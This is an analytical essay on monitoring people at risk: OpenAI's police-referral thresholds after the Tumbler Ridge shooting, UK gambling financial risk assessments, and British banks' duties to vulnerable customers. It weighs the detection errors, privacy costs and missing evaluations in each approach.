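On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned it but did not refer it to the police because they found no "credible and imminent planning". The shooter then used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

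OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for referring threats to the police. A user no longer needs to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it were discovered today. It isn't clear that the killings caused this change. In the letter, dated 26 February, O'Leary dated the work on new criteria to "several months ago", which would be before the attack, and OpenAI didn't answer when reporters asked for the date, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. But after the attack, OpenAI also promised to keep revising the criteria, review the thresholds of its automated systems and set up direct contacts with Canadian police.

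OpenAI's public wording on police referrals has also become firmer. In August 2025, OpenAI said it "may" refer cases involving an imminent threat to others, as quoted in heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*. By April 2026, OpenAI said in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it notifies police when a risk to others is imminent and credible.

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. It gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*) and no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*). But it received only 146 government requests for chat content in the previous six months, so it now seems to approach the police about users more often than governments ask to read their chats.

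Reporting thresholds tend to fall after a tragedy because missed threats are much more visible than false alarms. The account that OpenAI should have reported is now widely known, but few people know about the flagged accounts that looked just as alarming and came to nothing, and OpenAI hasn't said how many there were. A person who gets a mistaken police visit is unlikely to complain publicly, while eight bereaved families and a provincial premier can ask why nobody called the police. The premier, David Eby, said companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds" and called for a national minimum.

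Lawsuits add to this pressure. In September British Columbia sued OpenAI in California. The case centres on a duty to warn the police, which no court has ever applied to an AI company, according to Parminder Kumar Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026). In December OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, arguing that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI also said ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures support its claim that the model behaved well, but they could also lead a jury to wonder why the company saw so many warnings and told nobody.

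The shooter's chats have become material for the case. In September British Columbia's attorney general complained that OpenAI wouldn't share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). By December a judge had refused to keep them entirely sealed and allowed only narrow redactions.

The case for the lower threshold is strong. People planning violence don't necessarily type out a target, a weapon and a date, so a rule that requires all three will miss some of them. Police may also know things that OpenAI doesn't. Canadian police said they had been to the shooter's home several times over concerns about her mental health, so a report might have meant more to them than the same information did to OpenAI's reviewers.

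The earlier formula for how accurate an alert must be also favours reporting. Suppose that preventing a mass killing does 10,000 times as much good as a mistaken police visit does harm, and that visiting someone who is planning an attack has a one in ten chance of preventing it. A correct referral then does, on average, 1,000 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm, so referring someone does more good than harm if there is more than about a 0.1% chance that she is planning an attack. These numbers are invented, but almost any plausible numbers for mass violence give a low threshold.

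The argument doesn't apply to suicide, where a police visit may do more harm than good and there is no third party to protect. Using the lower threshold for self-harm would also affect far more users, about a million a week by OpenAI's estimate.

OpenAI doesn't appear to refer adults to police over self-harm. Its April 2026 policy mentions police only for harm to others. But the policy doesn't repeat the company's 2025 statement that it wasn't referring self-harm cases, so the exclusion now seems to be implied rather than stated.

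OpenAI's policy for teenagers is less settled. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought it "may be very reasonable" to call the authorities when a young person seriously discusses suicide and the company can't reach the parents. OpenAI later said it was working out when to contact emergency services in such cases.

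Pressure over suicides has already changed who is told when an AI system flags a user's messages. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that the company's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody had intervened. OpenAI announced its alerts for parents a week later, and Trusted Contact followed. Both are gentler than calling the police, and a teenager in Adam's position might well be better off with them. But stored flags are also evidence of what a company knew. After each death the company will have to explain why it told nobody, so its safest legal course is to tell someone sooner next time.

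## What do the UK's gambling checks show?

British gambling firms have for years faced similar pressure to notice customers in trouble. The Gambling Commission, which licenses them, repeatedly found customers who had quickly lost large sums without anyone checking on them, and bankrupt customers who got no help. Wiggin, a law firm that advises gambling businesses, writes in its commentary *Financial risk assessments to be introduced in stages* that the Commission's enforcement statements also suggested firms should get evidence that customers could afford to gamble more than the "national average". Many firms ended up asking their bigger spenders for payslips and bank statements.

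This angered many customers. A bank statement can show a bookmaker where a customer shops, whom she sends money to and whether she pays a therapist. The Gambling Commission's *Exploring gambler attitudes towards Financial Vulnerability and Financial Risk Check proposals* (2024) reports a survey of 1,000 online gamblers by the research company Yonder. In the survey, 14% remembered a gambling firm requiring details of their finances in the past year. The figure was 36% among those whose answers to a standard questionnaire put them at the highest risk of problem gambling.

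The Commission now dislikes the practice too. In the speech *Ethical Gambling Forum* (Miller, 2026), one of its executive directors called it "outdated, inconsistent and disproportionate". The Commission wants firms to check certain records instead, without involving the customer. In effect, it is arguing that some quiet monitoring can replace something more intrusive, which is a good argument if firms do stop asking for the statements.

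### Three checks with one name

Newspapers and politicians tend to call three different practices "affordability checks". Net deposits, the amount a customer pays in minus the amount she withdraws, trigger two of them.

| | Document request | Financial vulnerability check | Financial risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm sees | Bank statements, payslips | Public records, such as bankruptcies and court judgments | A rating and four facts from credit records |
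| When | The firm decides | At £150 of net deposits in 30 days | At first, above £5,000 of net deposits in 24 hours |
| What the customer does | Sends the documents | Nothing | Usually nothing |
| Status in December 2026 | In use | Compulsory | Approved, with no start date |

The assessments look for signs that a customer is already in financial trouble. In the April update *Financial risk assessments pilot* (Rhodes, 2026), the Commission's director of major policy projects insists that they aren't affordability checks, because they don't estimate a customer's income or how much she can afford to lose. Rhodes also complains about press reports that the assessments were driving people to illegal sites, when no firm had yet acted on any of them.

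She is right on both points, but the public's confusion came partly from the government. In the 2023 white paper that proposed the checks, the government wanted firms to find out whether someone's gambling was likely to be "unaffordable and harmful", according to the Gambling Commission's *Background*. A customer who had just sent her payslips to a bookmaker could hardly have known that they were collected under a separate policy.

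### Checking public records

Financial vulnerability checks became compulsory on 30 August 2024, with a threshold of £500 in net deposits over 30 days, which fell to £150 on 28 February 2025. According to *Summary of checks overall*, the Gambling Commission decided after consulting the public not to require firms to consider a customer's postcode or job title, so the check covers only public records of serious debt problems.

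*Financial vulnerability checks* (Webster and Sutcliffe, 2026), the best account of how the checks have gone, summarises what firms told the Commission about the £500 threshold. In the first three months, firms checked 7% of their active accounts on average, and most results came back within ten minutes. Most firms (68%) had already been running some version of the checks voluntarily for years.

The rule sets the latest point at which a firm must check a customer, but firms may check earlier. While 63% of firms waited for the threshold, 36% checked sooner, in some cases when a customer registered or made her first deposit. Checking early is convenient for firms because a check stays valid for six months, but it means the policy also affected people who had not spent enough to reach the threshold.

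Some firms also misunderstood what data they were getting. They told the Commission that the check gave them data from credit reference agencies, which the rules forbid. Webster and Sutcliffe think the staff who filled in the forms were probably mistaken, and that nobody had disclosed the data unlawfully. Even so, a firm that doesn't know what information it holds about its customers can't explain it to them properly. The Commission has since asked the companies that supply the data to teach firms what it contains.

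Another problem was that some firms respond automatically to county court judgments. A judgment can mean that someone owes a large sum or that they lost a dispute over a gas bill, and Webster and Sutcliffe worry that some of these automatic responses cause unnecessary trouble. They remind firms that a single judgment doesn't oblige them to stop an account, and suggest a temporary deposit limit while a member of staff looks into it.

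Most firms said the checks were useful and often led them to contact customers earlier. That is encouraging, but the firms were assessing their own work, and nobody has reported whether the customers they contacted then lost less money. The Commission calls the findings initial and has not yet published any for the £150 threshold, which must affect more people.

The checks also miss a lot. Suppose Dana started gambling and deposited £200 in a month. The firm would search for her in the bankruptcy and court records and find nothing, because nobody has taken her to court. But she is still moving balances between four credit cards, and may have missed payments on all of them. The firm would need her credit record to see that.

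### Testing the risk assessments

In a financial risk assessment, a credit reference agency checks the customer's borrowing record and reports to the gambling firm. Lenders normally share this information only among themselves, but in December 2023 the committee that oversees this sharing made an exception for gambling. This is clearly secondary use, since information about people's missed mortgage payments will reach bookmakers. But an assessment doesn't reveal the customer's gambling to lenders or affect the customer's credit score.

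The Commission tested the idea with the largest online firms from September 2024. *Financial risk assessments pilot* (Rhodes, 2025) describes how firms picked out accounts that had crossed high-spending thresholds in the past and sent the details to one or more of three agencies, which worked out what they would have reported at the time. Stage one covered inactive customers and stage two active ones. Data sharing for stage three ended in April 2025, and the Commission then spent about a year analysing the results.

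Stage two produced about 1.7 million assessments of roughly 860,000 accounts. The Commission says the pilot affected no consumers, meaning that no firm acted on a result. But firms sent many people's details to credit agencies to test whether the system worked.

In stage two, 97% of assessments were "frictionless", meaning that the agency could complete them without the customer doing anything. The figure was 95% in stage one, and the white paper had expected 80%. This spares most customers from sending bank statements, but it mostly shows that agencies can find people in their files. It doesn't measure whether the ratings are accurate, because an agency that found 97% of customers and rated them at random would get the same score.

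About 3% of assessments were of people with "thin files", whom the agency could identify but knew little about. The Commission counts these assessments as frictionless and treats the customers as showing no financial risk. This spares young people and recent borrowers some trouble, but someone who owes money only to her family or a loan shark is also treated as showing no risk.

Two of the agencies each compared the high-spending gamblers with its own wider UK population. The gamblers were two to four times as likely to have a debt management plan (an arrangement to repay debts in smaller instalments) and two to five times as likely to have defaulted on a debt in the last 12 months. The multiples varied between gambling firms.

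These ratios support the Commission's view that many heavy spenders are in trouble. They don't show that gambling caused the debts, and Rhodes doesn't give the underlying rates. If 2% of the comparison population had recently defaulted, for example, 4% to 10% of the gamblers had, and firms would have to check 10 to 25 gamblers to find one with a recent default.

These flags would mostly be accurate because they report defaults that lenders have recorded, whereas a classifier's flag that Dana is suicidal is an uncertain inference. Mistakes could still happen if, for example, the record is out of date, the file belongs to someone else, or a real default has nothing to do with gambling.

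But the agencies often gave firms inconsistent results. Some use data from sectors that others ignore, and each has its own ratings. Harris Hagan, another law firm, noted after stage one that a green rating meant different things at different agencies. In stage two, firms still got different results and lacked the information to understand why. Rhodes doesn't say how often this happened, though that is probably the most useful number the pilot could have produced.

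### One account in a thousand

The Commission says that only about 1 account in 1,000 would need an assessment and be unable to get a frictionless one. Out of a million active accounts, about 3%, or 30,000, would cross the thresholds in the original proposal. If agencies fail to match 3% of those, 900 of the million accounts would be left, or 0.09%, which the Commission rounds to 0.1%. At the white paper's failure rate of 20%, 6,000 accounts would be left.

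The estimate uses the failure rate for assessments as if it were the rate for accounts, even though many accounts in stage two had more than one assessment. If firms could try a second agency when the first one failed, fewer than 900 customers might be left without a successful assessment.

The risk is practically zero for someone who bets £5 on the Grand National, but 3 in 100 for someone who crosses the threshold. Among those who cross it, under-25s were more likely to go unmatched, and people who have recently moved to Britain or changed their name may be too.

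Some of the failures were the firms' fault, because they had let people register with an initial instead of a first name, or with a commercial address, and the agencies couldn't match them. Evans (2026) reports in *Gambling Commission warns poor ID checks undermined FRA pilot scheme* that the Commission warned about this in August.

The figure also leaves out everyone an agency matches and then flags. If 10% of the 30,000 (the top of the invented range above) had a recent default, gambling firms might contact 3,000 people or limit their deposits. In her April update, Rhodes accepts that firms see this as friction too, but replies that helping these customers is the purpose of the policy. That's fair, though it means "frictionless" describes the check and not necessarily what follows it.

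### What the Commission decided

On 7 July 2026 the Gambling Commission announced that it would introduce financial risk assessments in stages, starting with the largest firms. *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026) gives the thresholds, all in net deposits, but the Commission will set the intermediate ones later.

| | Aged 25 and over | Under 25 and other high-risk groups |
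|---|---|---|
| First stage | Over £5,000 in 24 hours | Over £2,500 in 24 hours |
| Final stage | Over £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | Over £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |

Fewer than 0.5% of customers deposit more than £5,000 in a day. This threshold keeps bookmakers out of most people's credit records, but it also excludes most people too poor to deposit that much. Someone on a low wage could lose everything she has without triggering an assessment, much as the gambler RTM could never reach Sky Betting's financial triggers. In *Financial risk assessments update*, published with the decision, Rhodes (2026) answers that credit information is too sensitive for firms to see at lower levels of spending, and that they must already watch all their customers for other signs, such as the time they spend gambling. The Commission has therefore knowingly accepted less protection in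 exchange for more privacy.

When a customer crosses the threshold, the agency will send the firm an overall rating and information on four points:

1. defaults
2. multiple arrears
3. significant arrears
4. whether the customer has a debt management plan

The firm then considers this along with whatever else it knows about her. It might send her less marketing, help her set a deposit limit, take stronger action, or decide she is fine.

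Firms may not use the information for commercial purposes. RTM's experience shows why people would want that rule, but it may be difficult to enforce. A clean result is commercially valuable because it identifies a heavy spender who can keep spending. If a firm marketed more heavily to such customers, an outsider would struggle to prove that it had used the credit data to target them.

The Commission also promised that in the early stages it won't punish a firm for failing to act on an assessment, as long as the firm meets its existing duties. Firms had worried that the Commission would expect more of them than they thought appropriate, and the promise may stop them from panicking and closing accounts. But for a while firms must look at customers' debts without having to do anything about them, so customers lose some privacy and may get nothing in return.

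Wiggin doubts that the promise is worth much, as does Mishcon de Reya, another law firm that advises gambling companies, in *Gambling Commission confirms introduction of financial risk assessments* (2026). Gambling companies already have a duty to respond to signs of harm, and a company that knows a customer has defaulted on her debts can't easily claim that it saw none. AI companies that store flags about their users have the same problem.

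By December the assessments still had no start date. In November the Commission set up two groups to prepare for them, one for delivery and one for credit information, according to *UKGC Sets Up Two Groups For Financial Risk Checks* (2026). Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups*, reports that the Commission will confirm the timeline for the first stage at the end of the year, but it doesn't seem to have done so yet.

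### An evaluation that hasn't appeared

The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen), an independent research institute, evaluated the pilot. In April Rhodes said NatCen's reports would come out alongside the decision on what to do next. The decision came in July, but no NatCen report on the pilot seems to have followed, and Mishcon de Reya objects that the Commission went ahead without publishing the full findings.

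NatCen is also evaluating the wider gambling reforms, and the Gambling Commission plans to publish a report on them by the end of 2026. The report won't cover the risk assessments because they haven't started, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Gambling*.

James Noyes, who sat on the advisory group for that evaluation, resigned in May over this. In his resignation letter, quoted in BettingJobs' *A shambles*, he called it "astonishing" to roll out the checks before any meaningful independent evaluation. Miller replied that "you can't evaluate something until you have implemented it".

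Miller is right that a test on old accounts can't show how customers will react. But the Commission could still evaluate the policy before applying it to everyone. It could choose at random which eligible customers get an assessment in the first stage, then compare their losses and debts with those of the others a year later. The Norwegian researchers tested phone calls to heavy losers in a similar way. The rollout is in stages anyway, so this would cost little, and it would be a pity if the Commission finished it without knowing whether the checks had helped anyone.

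### The case against, and who is making it

Most of the loudest critics have money at stake. Gambling firms earn a large share of their revenue from heavy spenders, racing depends on betting for income, and the law firms advise gambling businesses. The Commission has an interest too, since it ran the pilot, judged it a success and now has to defend the result. *Data inconsistences and ‘self-harm on an immense scale’* (Evans, 2026) reports that Louie French, the opposition's spokesman on gambling, urged ministers to "take control of the gambling commission" after the July announcement. His party had proposed the assessments when it was in government.

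The critics' best argument is about the quality of the data. Wiggin understands that the same customer can get materially different results from two agencies, or from one agency at different times, and asks what a firm should do when one agency flags a customer and another doesn't. Rhodes replies in the July update that the differences mostly come from timing, or from one agency underestimating someone's difficulties, and that firms' present methods are far less consistent. If so, a flag is usually reliable, but a clear result is less so. Her answer is plausible, but she doesn't publish the figures needed to check it.

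Wiggin also says that firms will get only a colour rating and won't know what it is based on. The Commission's list of four data points only partly answers this, because a firm would still want to know how old a default is and how much money it involved. Rhodes accepts that the agencies need to improve on this, but any improvement will give bookmakers more detail about people's debts. OpenAI faces the same choice over how much to put in its alerts to trusted contacts.

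Whether customers must provide documents is also disputed. Miller has said that firms shouldn't ask for them after an assessment and that customers could rightly refuse, while Rhodes says that some customers may still have to provide them. These statements are mostly compatible, because Miller was talking about people whom an agency has assessed and Rhodes about people whom no agency can match, though Mishcon de Reya calls them contradictory. When Miller told a conference in May that the Commission didn't require payslips and bank statements in practice, Joanne Whittaker, who runs the bookmaker Betfred, answered, "That's simply not true is it?" Firms remember the old enforcement statements, which Wiggin says the Commission has never officially retracted. Until it does, cautious firms may keep asking for documents, and customers would then face these intrusive requests as well as the background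 assessment.

Another worry is that customers who dislike the checks will move to illegal sites, which needn't check anyone or respect a deposit limit. Rhodes replies that the industry itself blames document requests for putting people off, so replacing them should keep more customers on legal sites. She also thinks customers are less likely to leave if firms respond proportionately. Both sides could be right about different customers. Someone with nothing to hide may be glad not to hand over her bank statements, while someone whose deposits have just been limited because of her arrears has a reason to go elsewhere.

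Nobody seems to have measured how many customers would move to illegal sites because of the checks. Miller's speech lists what the Commission did about illegal gambling in 2025–26, including 741 cease-and-desist notices and nearly 400,000 web addresses reported to search engines, but these figures measure enforcement, not how many customers the illegal sites have. The number matters because the people who leave are probably among those the policy is most meant to protect. If moving to an illegal site harms a flagged customer as much as support would help them, the policy does more harm than good once more than half of flagged customers leave. If support does only a ninth as much good as moving does harm, that threshold falls to 10%.

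Customers can also move between legal firms. The £150 threshold applies to deposits with one firm, so someone with accounts at four firms could deposit £140 in each without reaching it.

The white paper estimated that the financial checks would cost the industry between £380 million and £710 million a year in gross gambling yield (what customers stake minus what they win). Mishcon de Reya points out that this estimate was made before the tax on online gaming nearly doubled to 40%, and that the Commission hasn't published a new one. It's reasonable to ask for an update, but the loss isn't simply a cost to set against the benefit, since the checks are meant to get people in debt to gamble less, which reduces what firms earn from them.

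Rhodes expects the lost revenue to come mainly from customers in financial difficulty. Wiggin suspects that much of it will come from solvent people who resent the intrusion and leave or cut back. People in racing have a similar fear, and many of the sport's supporters told the Commission that the proposals were disproportionate. The Commission could use figures from the first stage to find out who is right if it asks firms to record whether the customers who left had been flagged.

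Some people who have suffered gambling harm and some academics criticised the checks because they wanted lower thresholds, checks on every customer, or a third party to run the process instead of gambling firms.

### What gamblers think of it

After watching short videos about the proposals, 74% of the people in Yonder's survey said they would support introducing the proposals, and 7% disagreed. Support was lower among heavier gamblers, at 59% of those with four or more active accounts and 64% of those at the highest risk of problem gambling. The report's summary gives lower figures of 70%, 56% and 54%, with no explanation for the difference. On credit data specifically, 65% were favourable and 14% unfavourable.

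The videos came from the Commission, which wanted the checks, so the survey may slightly overstate support. It was also done in 2023, before anyone had faced either check in its compulsory form. Only 22% thought the proposals were relevant to their own gambling, so many supporters were agreeing to checks on other people. Among the people at highest risk, who are more likely to face a check, 42% called the package disproportionate and only 24% disagreed. Most of this group still supported it, so some people apparently want checks they consider excessive.

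In Yonder's focus groups, one frequent gambler who had chased his losses said, "I wish something was there to snap me out of it", but admitted that he might not have appreciated it at the time. This is about the best argument for monitoring people who haven't asked for it. However, he was speaking in hindsight, and people who look back with resentment may be less willing to take part in a focus group.

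Participants were mostly used to credit checks, which they go through for phones and mortgages, but they disliked the idea of a gambling firm having the result. "I do not trust gambling companies with my data," said one, who added that he trusted his bank. They also worried that a mortgage lender might find out that they gambled. The one-way flow of data addresses that worry, but only good behaviour by gambling firms can address the distrust of them.

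The survey also suggests that the Commission is being more cautious about checks than gamblers would be. When Yonder asked about a threshold of £1,000 in losses over 24 hours, 35% thought it was too high and 6% thought it was too low. The Commission's first stage will start at £5,000 in deposits.

### Why a chat has no £5,000 threshold

An AI company could borrow some of this design. The credit agency keeps the full record and gives the gambling firm only a short result, which the firm may use for one purpose. The pilot is also worth copying. A company could run a new dependence classifier on old conversations and publish how often two versions of it disagree about the same user before it messages any users about the results. It would still be analysing chats without users noticing, just as the gambling pilot sent customers' details to the agencies, but it would learn about the classifier's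 mistakes before they affected anyone.

The threshold is much harder to copy. A deposit of £5,000 is the same amount at every firm, and a customer can look up the rule, see how close she is and complain if the firm has miscounted. Dana can't check a message like "I can't keep doing this" against a rule in the same way. A classifier can score it, and the company can decide to act above 0.8, but the score depends on the model. Another company's model, or the next version of the same one, might give the message 0.5. Dana can ask a lender to correct a default she thinks a credit agency has wrongly recorded, but nobody holds a record that would settle whether she was in despair when she wrote the message.

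A spending threshold also protects the privacy of people below it. Gambling firms have to count deposits anyway, and they can use the count to decide whose credit records to check. Even at the final thresholds, about 97% of accounts would never have an assessment. To detect suicide risk, an AI company has to analyse everyone's chats, which are themselves the sensitive records, to find the few that cross the threshold. To detect dependence, it might be able to count visits first and analyse only the chats of people whose use has risen sharply. That wouldn't work for someone who opens an assistant only once, in a crisis.

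Finally, gambling firms have an obvious response. The harm is losing money, and a deposit limit, like the gambling blocks that banks offer, directly restricts it. The equivalent for Dana would be a limit on how much she can talk to the assistant at three in the morning, which might get her to sleep or might take away the only thing she still confides in.

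## What do banks' duties to vulnerable customers show?

Dana's bank can see things that her assistant can't, such as the payday loan arriving, the minimum payments going out to four card companies and the online order she placed at 3:40 in the morning. But it has never read the words "I can't keep doing this." Unlike an AI company, a British bank has a regulator that has spent years telling it how to treat customers in trouble.

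The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks, insurers and lenders, defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly if a firm doesn't take enough care. The FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) groups those circumstances under four "drivers".

| Driver | Examples |
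|---|---|
| Health | Severe illness, addiction, a mental health condition |
| Life events | Bereavement, job loss, domestic abuse |
| Resilience | Heavy debts, erratic income, low savings |
| Capability | Poor literacy, weak digital skills, little confidence with money |

Dana's debts alone would put her on this list. In February 2020, 46% of UK adults had at least one characteristic of vulnerability, and by October, during the pandemic, 53% did. The FCA adds that many of them won't come to harm, and suggests that firms avoid using the word "vulnerable" with customers.

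Because the category of vulnerable customers is so wide, most of a model's flags can be right even if it makes many errors. Suppose a bank's model catches 90% of vulnerable customers and wrongly flags 20% of the others. That error rate would be hopeless for detecting suicide risk, which is much rarer, but if half of all customers are vulnerable, 82% of the bank's flags will be right. But the bank learns very little from a correct flag, because the customer could have cancer, have just divorced or be unable to use the app. Someone still has to find out which in order to help her.

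### Listening or looking

In its guidance, the FCA mostly asks bank staff to listen. They should respond when a customer tells them about a need, when her file mentions one, or when they notice a clear indicator. The FCA lists missed payments, repeated unarranged overdrafts, signs of confusion, mentions of medication and phrases such as "I can't pay". Staff who notice one should encourage the customer to say more, but they needn't keep asking if she clearly doesn't want to. The FCA doesn't expect them to go further than this to "proactively identify vulnerability".

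So if Dana said "I can't keep doing this" to her bank on the phone, the employee should gently ask what she meant. The bank would not have to search six months of her transactions first. The guidance lets larger firms decide whether to analyse their data to find where vulnerable customers fare badly.

The Consumer Duty, which the FCA introduced in July 2023, gives banks more reason to identify vulnerable customers. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and check whether any group gets worse outcomes than the rest. A bank can hardly make that check for vulnerable customers without some idea of who they are.

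The FCA checked on progress in 2024 and published the results in March 2025 in *Firms' treatment of customers in vulnerable circumstances*. It surveyed 725 firms, questioned 29 of them about how they monitor outcomes, and asked seven banks and building societies how they handle bereavement and power of attorney. It decided not to change the 2021 guidance.

The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) found that most of the 29 firms couldn't show that they monitored outcomes effectively. They often tracked things like the length of calls, which is a poor measure of whether the customer was better off. In the larger survey, more than 85% of retail firms said they had taken significant action to consider vulnerable customers when designing products, but only 29% said they tested how a product affected those customers. That survey was voluntary, so the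 firms that didn't answer may well be doing worse.

In a separate survey of wealth managers, 49% of stockbroking firms with retail clients hadn't identified any vulnerable clients. Wealthy investors may be less vulnerable than most people, but they still fall ill and lose spouses. If even one client in ten was vulnerable, a firm with 100 clients should have found about ten.

Identifying vulnerable customers is still a weak point for firms. The FCA surveyed another 38 firms in October 2025. Panayi reports in *FCA spotlights vulnerability in latest Consumer Duty review* that the regulator saw "encouraging steps" but again listed identification among the areas for improvement.

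### Why customers don't tell their banks

Banks that wait for customers to disclose a vulnerability favour those who find it easy to speak up. Critical Research's *Vulnerability review* (2024) draws on a survey of 1,500 people and interviews with 20, which the FCA commissioned. Only about four in ten people with characteristics of vulnerability had ever told a financial firm about their circumstances, and those with mental health conditions were among the least likely to. This is the main argument for inferring vulnerability from data, because a bank that acts only on what customers tell it will miss most vulnerable customers, including some of those in the worst trouble.

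The reasons people gave for keeping quiet complicate the argument. The FCA's *Vulnerable customers encouraged to open up to firms to get the right support* (2025) and Financial Planning Today's *44% of vulnerable customers report negative experience* give these figures:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Embarrassed | 37% |
| Don't want different treatment | 24% |
| Worried about getting a worse deal | 23% |
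| Didn't know the firm would help | 19% |
| Security concerns | 16% |
| Circumstances don't affect their finances | 16% |
| Not relevant | 11% |

Critical Research asked only people who felt uncomfortable about disclosing for these reasons, so they may not explain why nearly 60% of vulnerable customers stay silent. It describes this group as a quarter of vulnerable customers, but 438 of the 1,000 vulnerable respondents seem to have answered the question. Even using the larger figure, only about 16% of all vulnerable respondents gave embarrassment as a reason.

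Many of the rest may have had nothing they wanted to tell their bank. Louise, one of the people interviewed, hadn't mentioned her heart condition because "it's got nothing to do with them". She counts towards the gap, but she isn't obviously missing out on anything, and a bank that inferred her condition from her pharmacy payments would be overriding her sensible decision not to share it.

Banks could also do more with what customers already tell them. Of those who had disclosed something, 74% thought the firm asked the right questions, but only 58% said it made changes as a result. About 18% of all vulnerable customers, then, had disclosed something and reported no change. Some of them wanted something the firm couldn't give. Others were like Bridget, who is blind and whose providers keep asking her to read out reference numbers. Inferring her vulnerability wouldn't help, because her providers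 already know she is blind.

Banks could also ask customers about their needs much more often. Only 19% of vulnerable customers said a firm had encouraged them to disclose, yet they make up nearly half of everyone who disclosed. The survey can't show that the encouragement led them to do so, but a bank could test this cheaply by asking a random group of customers whether they need anything and comparing their answers with what other customers volunteer.

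### What a bank statement gives away

Transaction data can reveal a great deal about a bank's customers. *The association between gambling and financial, social, and health outcomes* (Muggleton, Parpart and colleagues, 2021) used anonymised records from Lloyds Banking Group, the UK's largest retail bank, to compare people's gambling with 31 measures of how their lives were going. One sample covered about 102,000 customers throughout 2018. Another covered 6.5 million customers who were active in 2013, whom the researchers followed for about five years.

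In the 2018 sample, 43% of customers made at least one electronic gambling payment. Half of these gamblers spent £125 or less on gambling in the year, but the top 1% gambled more than 58% of their income. When gambling rose by ten percentage points as a share of a customer's spending, the rate of payday borrowing the following month rose from 0.97% to 1.47%, and the likelihood of missing a mortgage payment nearly doubled, after controlling for age, sex and income. Heavier gamblers also spent less on hobbies and social activities, and were more likely to buy things between one and five in the morning.

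Heavier gambling in 2013 was associated with more unemployment and disability in the years that followed. Among 44-year-old women, 50 in 10,000 of those who didn't gamble died within five years, compared with 69 in 10,000 of those whose gambling made up 30% of their spending.

Muggleton and colleagues say these findings don't prove that gambling caused the harm. Illness or loneliness could lead people to gamble, and the bank didn't know why anyone died. The records also omit cash bets and payments through services such as PayPal. Lloyds funded the work and had employed some of the researchers, but it had no evident interest in making gambling look bad.

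Even if gambling does cause the harm, these patterns would make poor predictions about individuals. If a bank warned 10,000 of those women that they were at risk of dying, 9,931 of them would still be alive five years later. Some records are also too ambiguous to use. The researchers gave up on measuring divorce, for example. They also gave up on public transport, because frequent fares might mean that someone travels a lot within a city or that they are poor and live in the countryside.

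Bank records are far better at showing the gambling itself. A customer who spreads her deposits across several bookmakers can stay below the threshold for a financial vulnerability check at each one, but her bank can see the total. It can also see sudden changes in how much she gambles. Of the people who gambled more than a tenth of their spending in the spring of 2015, about 7% hadn't gambled at all six months earlier.

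The customers had agreed to research through the privacy notice they received on opening an account, but they hadn't specifically asked to take part in this study. Lloyds' privacy committee approved the project as part of a strategy to help vulnerable customers. These arrangements seem fair enough for anonymous research with an obvious public benefit, but they would be a much weaker basis for telling a particular customer that her bank has noticed she isn't sleeping.

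Some banks have begun to use AI to look for vulnerable customers. The FCA listed this as good practice after examining the seven banks and building societies, but did not say which signals the software uses, how often it is wrong or whether customers know about it. By late 2026 it was collecting further examples of good and poor practice in its *AI in financial services* (2026). No British bank seems to have published error rates for such a system, which makes it hard to tell good practice from bad.

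*CII calls out “hesitant” vulnerable customer data processing* (Simms, 2026) reports on guidance from the Chartered Insurance Institute, a professional body, which describes firms as hesitant to process vulnerable customers' data. Some of that hesitation is probably wise, because processing health data requires special legal grounds.

### A block, a delay and a note

Banks protect vulnerable customers in several ways, which differ in how much the bank has to know.

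| | Gambling block | Payment warning or delay | Vulnerability marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The customer | The bank | The customer, staff or a model |
| What the bank infers | Nothing | This payment may be a scam | Possibly something about her health or life |
| How long it lasts | Until she switches it off | Minutes to days | Until someone deletes it |

A gambling block stops card payments to gambling firms. The customer switches it on, usually in the bank's app, and many banks make her wait a day or more to remove it, so she can't undo it on impulse. The bank doesn't have to work out whether she is addicted, and the decision to block payments stays with her. Isaac, another of Critical Research's interviewees, hadn't told his bank about his gambling addiction because he thought it would just "stop me from gambling", which wasn't how he wanted to deal with it.

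The FCA has praised these blocks since 2021 without publishing figures on whether they reduce gambling. People who switch one on have already decided to cut down, so a later fall in their card payments to gambling firms would be weak evidence that the block caused it. They can also get round a block with cash or a transfer to someone else's account. A bank could learn more by promoting the block to a random half of its customers who gamble and comparing the two halves' spending. Because the block is cheap and voluntary, the case for offering it doesn't depend on a large effect.

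A customer may know what she needs and still not get it. The 2021 guidance describes a woman with post-traumatic stress disorder who asked her bank to lower her cash withdrawal limit, but the bank refused. During a later episode of poor mental health, she spent all her benefit money at once and had to ask a charity for food bank vouchers two weeks in a row. The lower limit would have helped her more than any monitoring.

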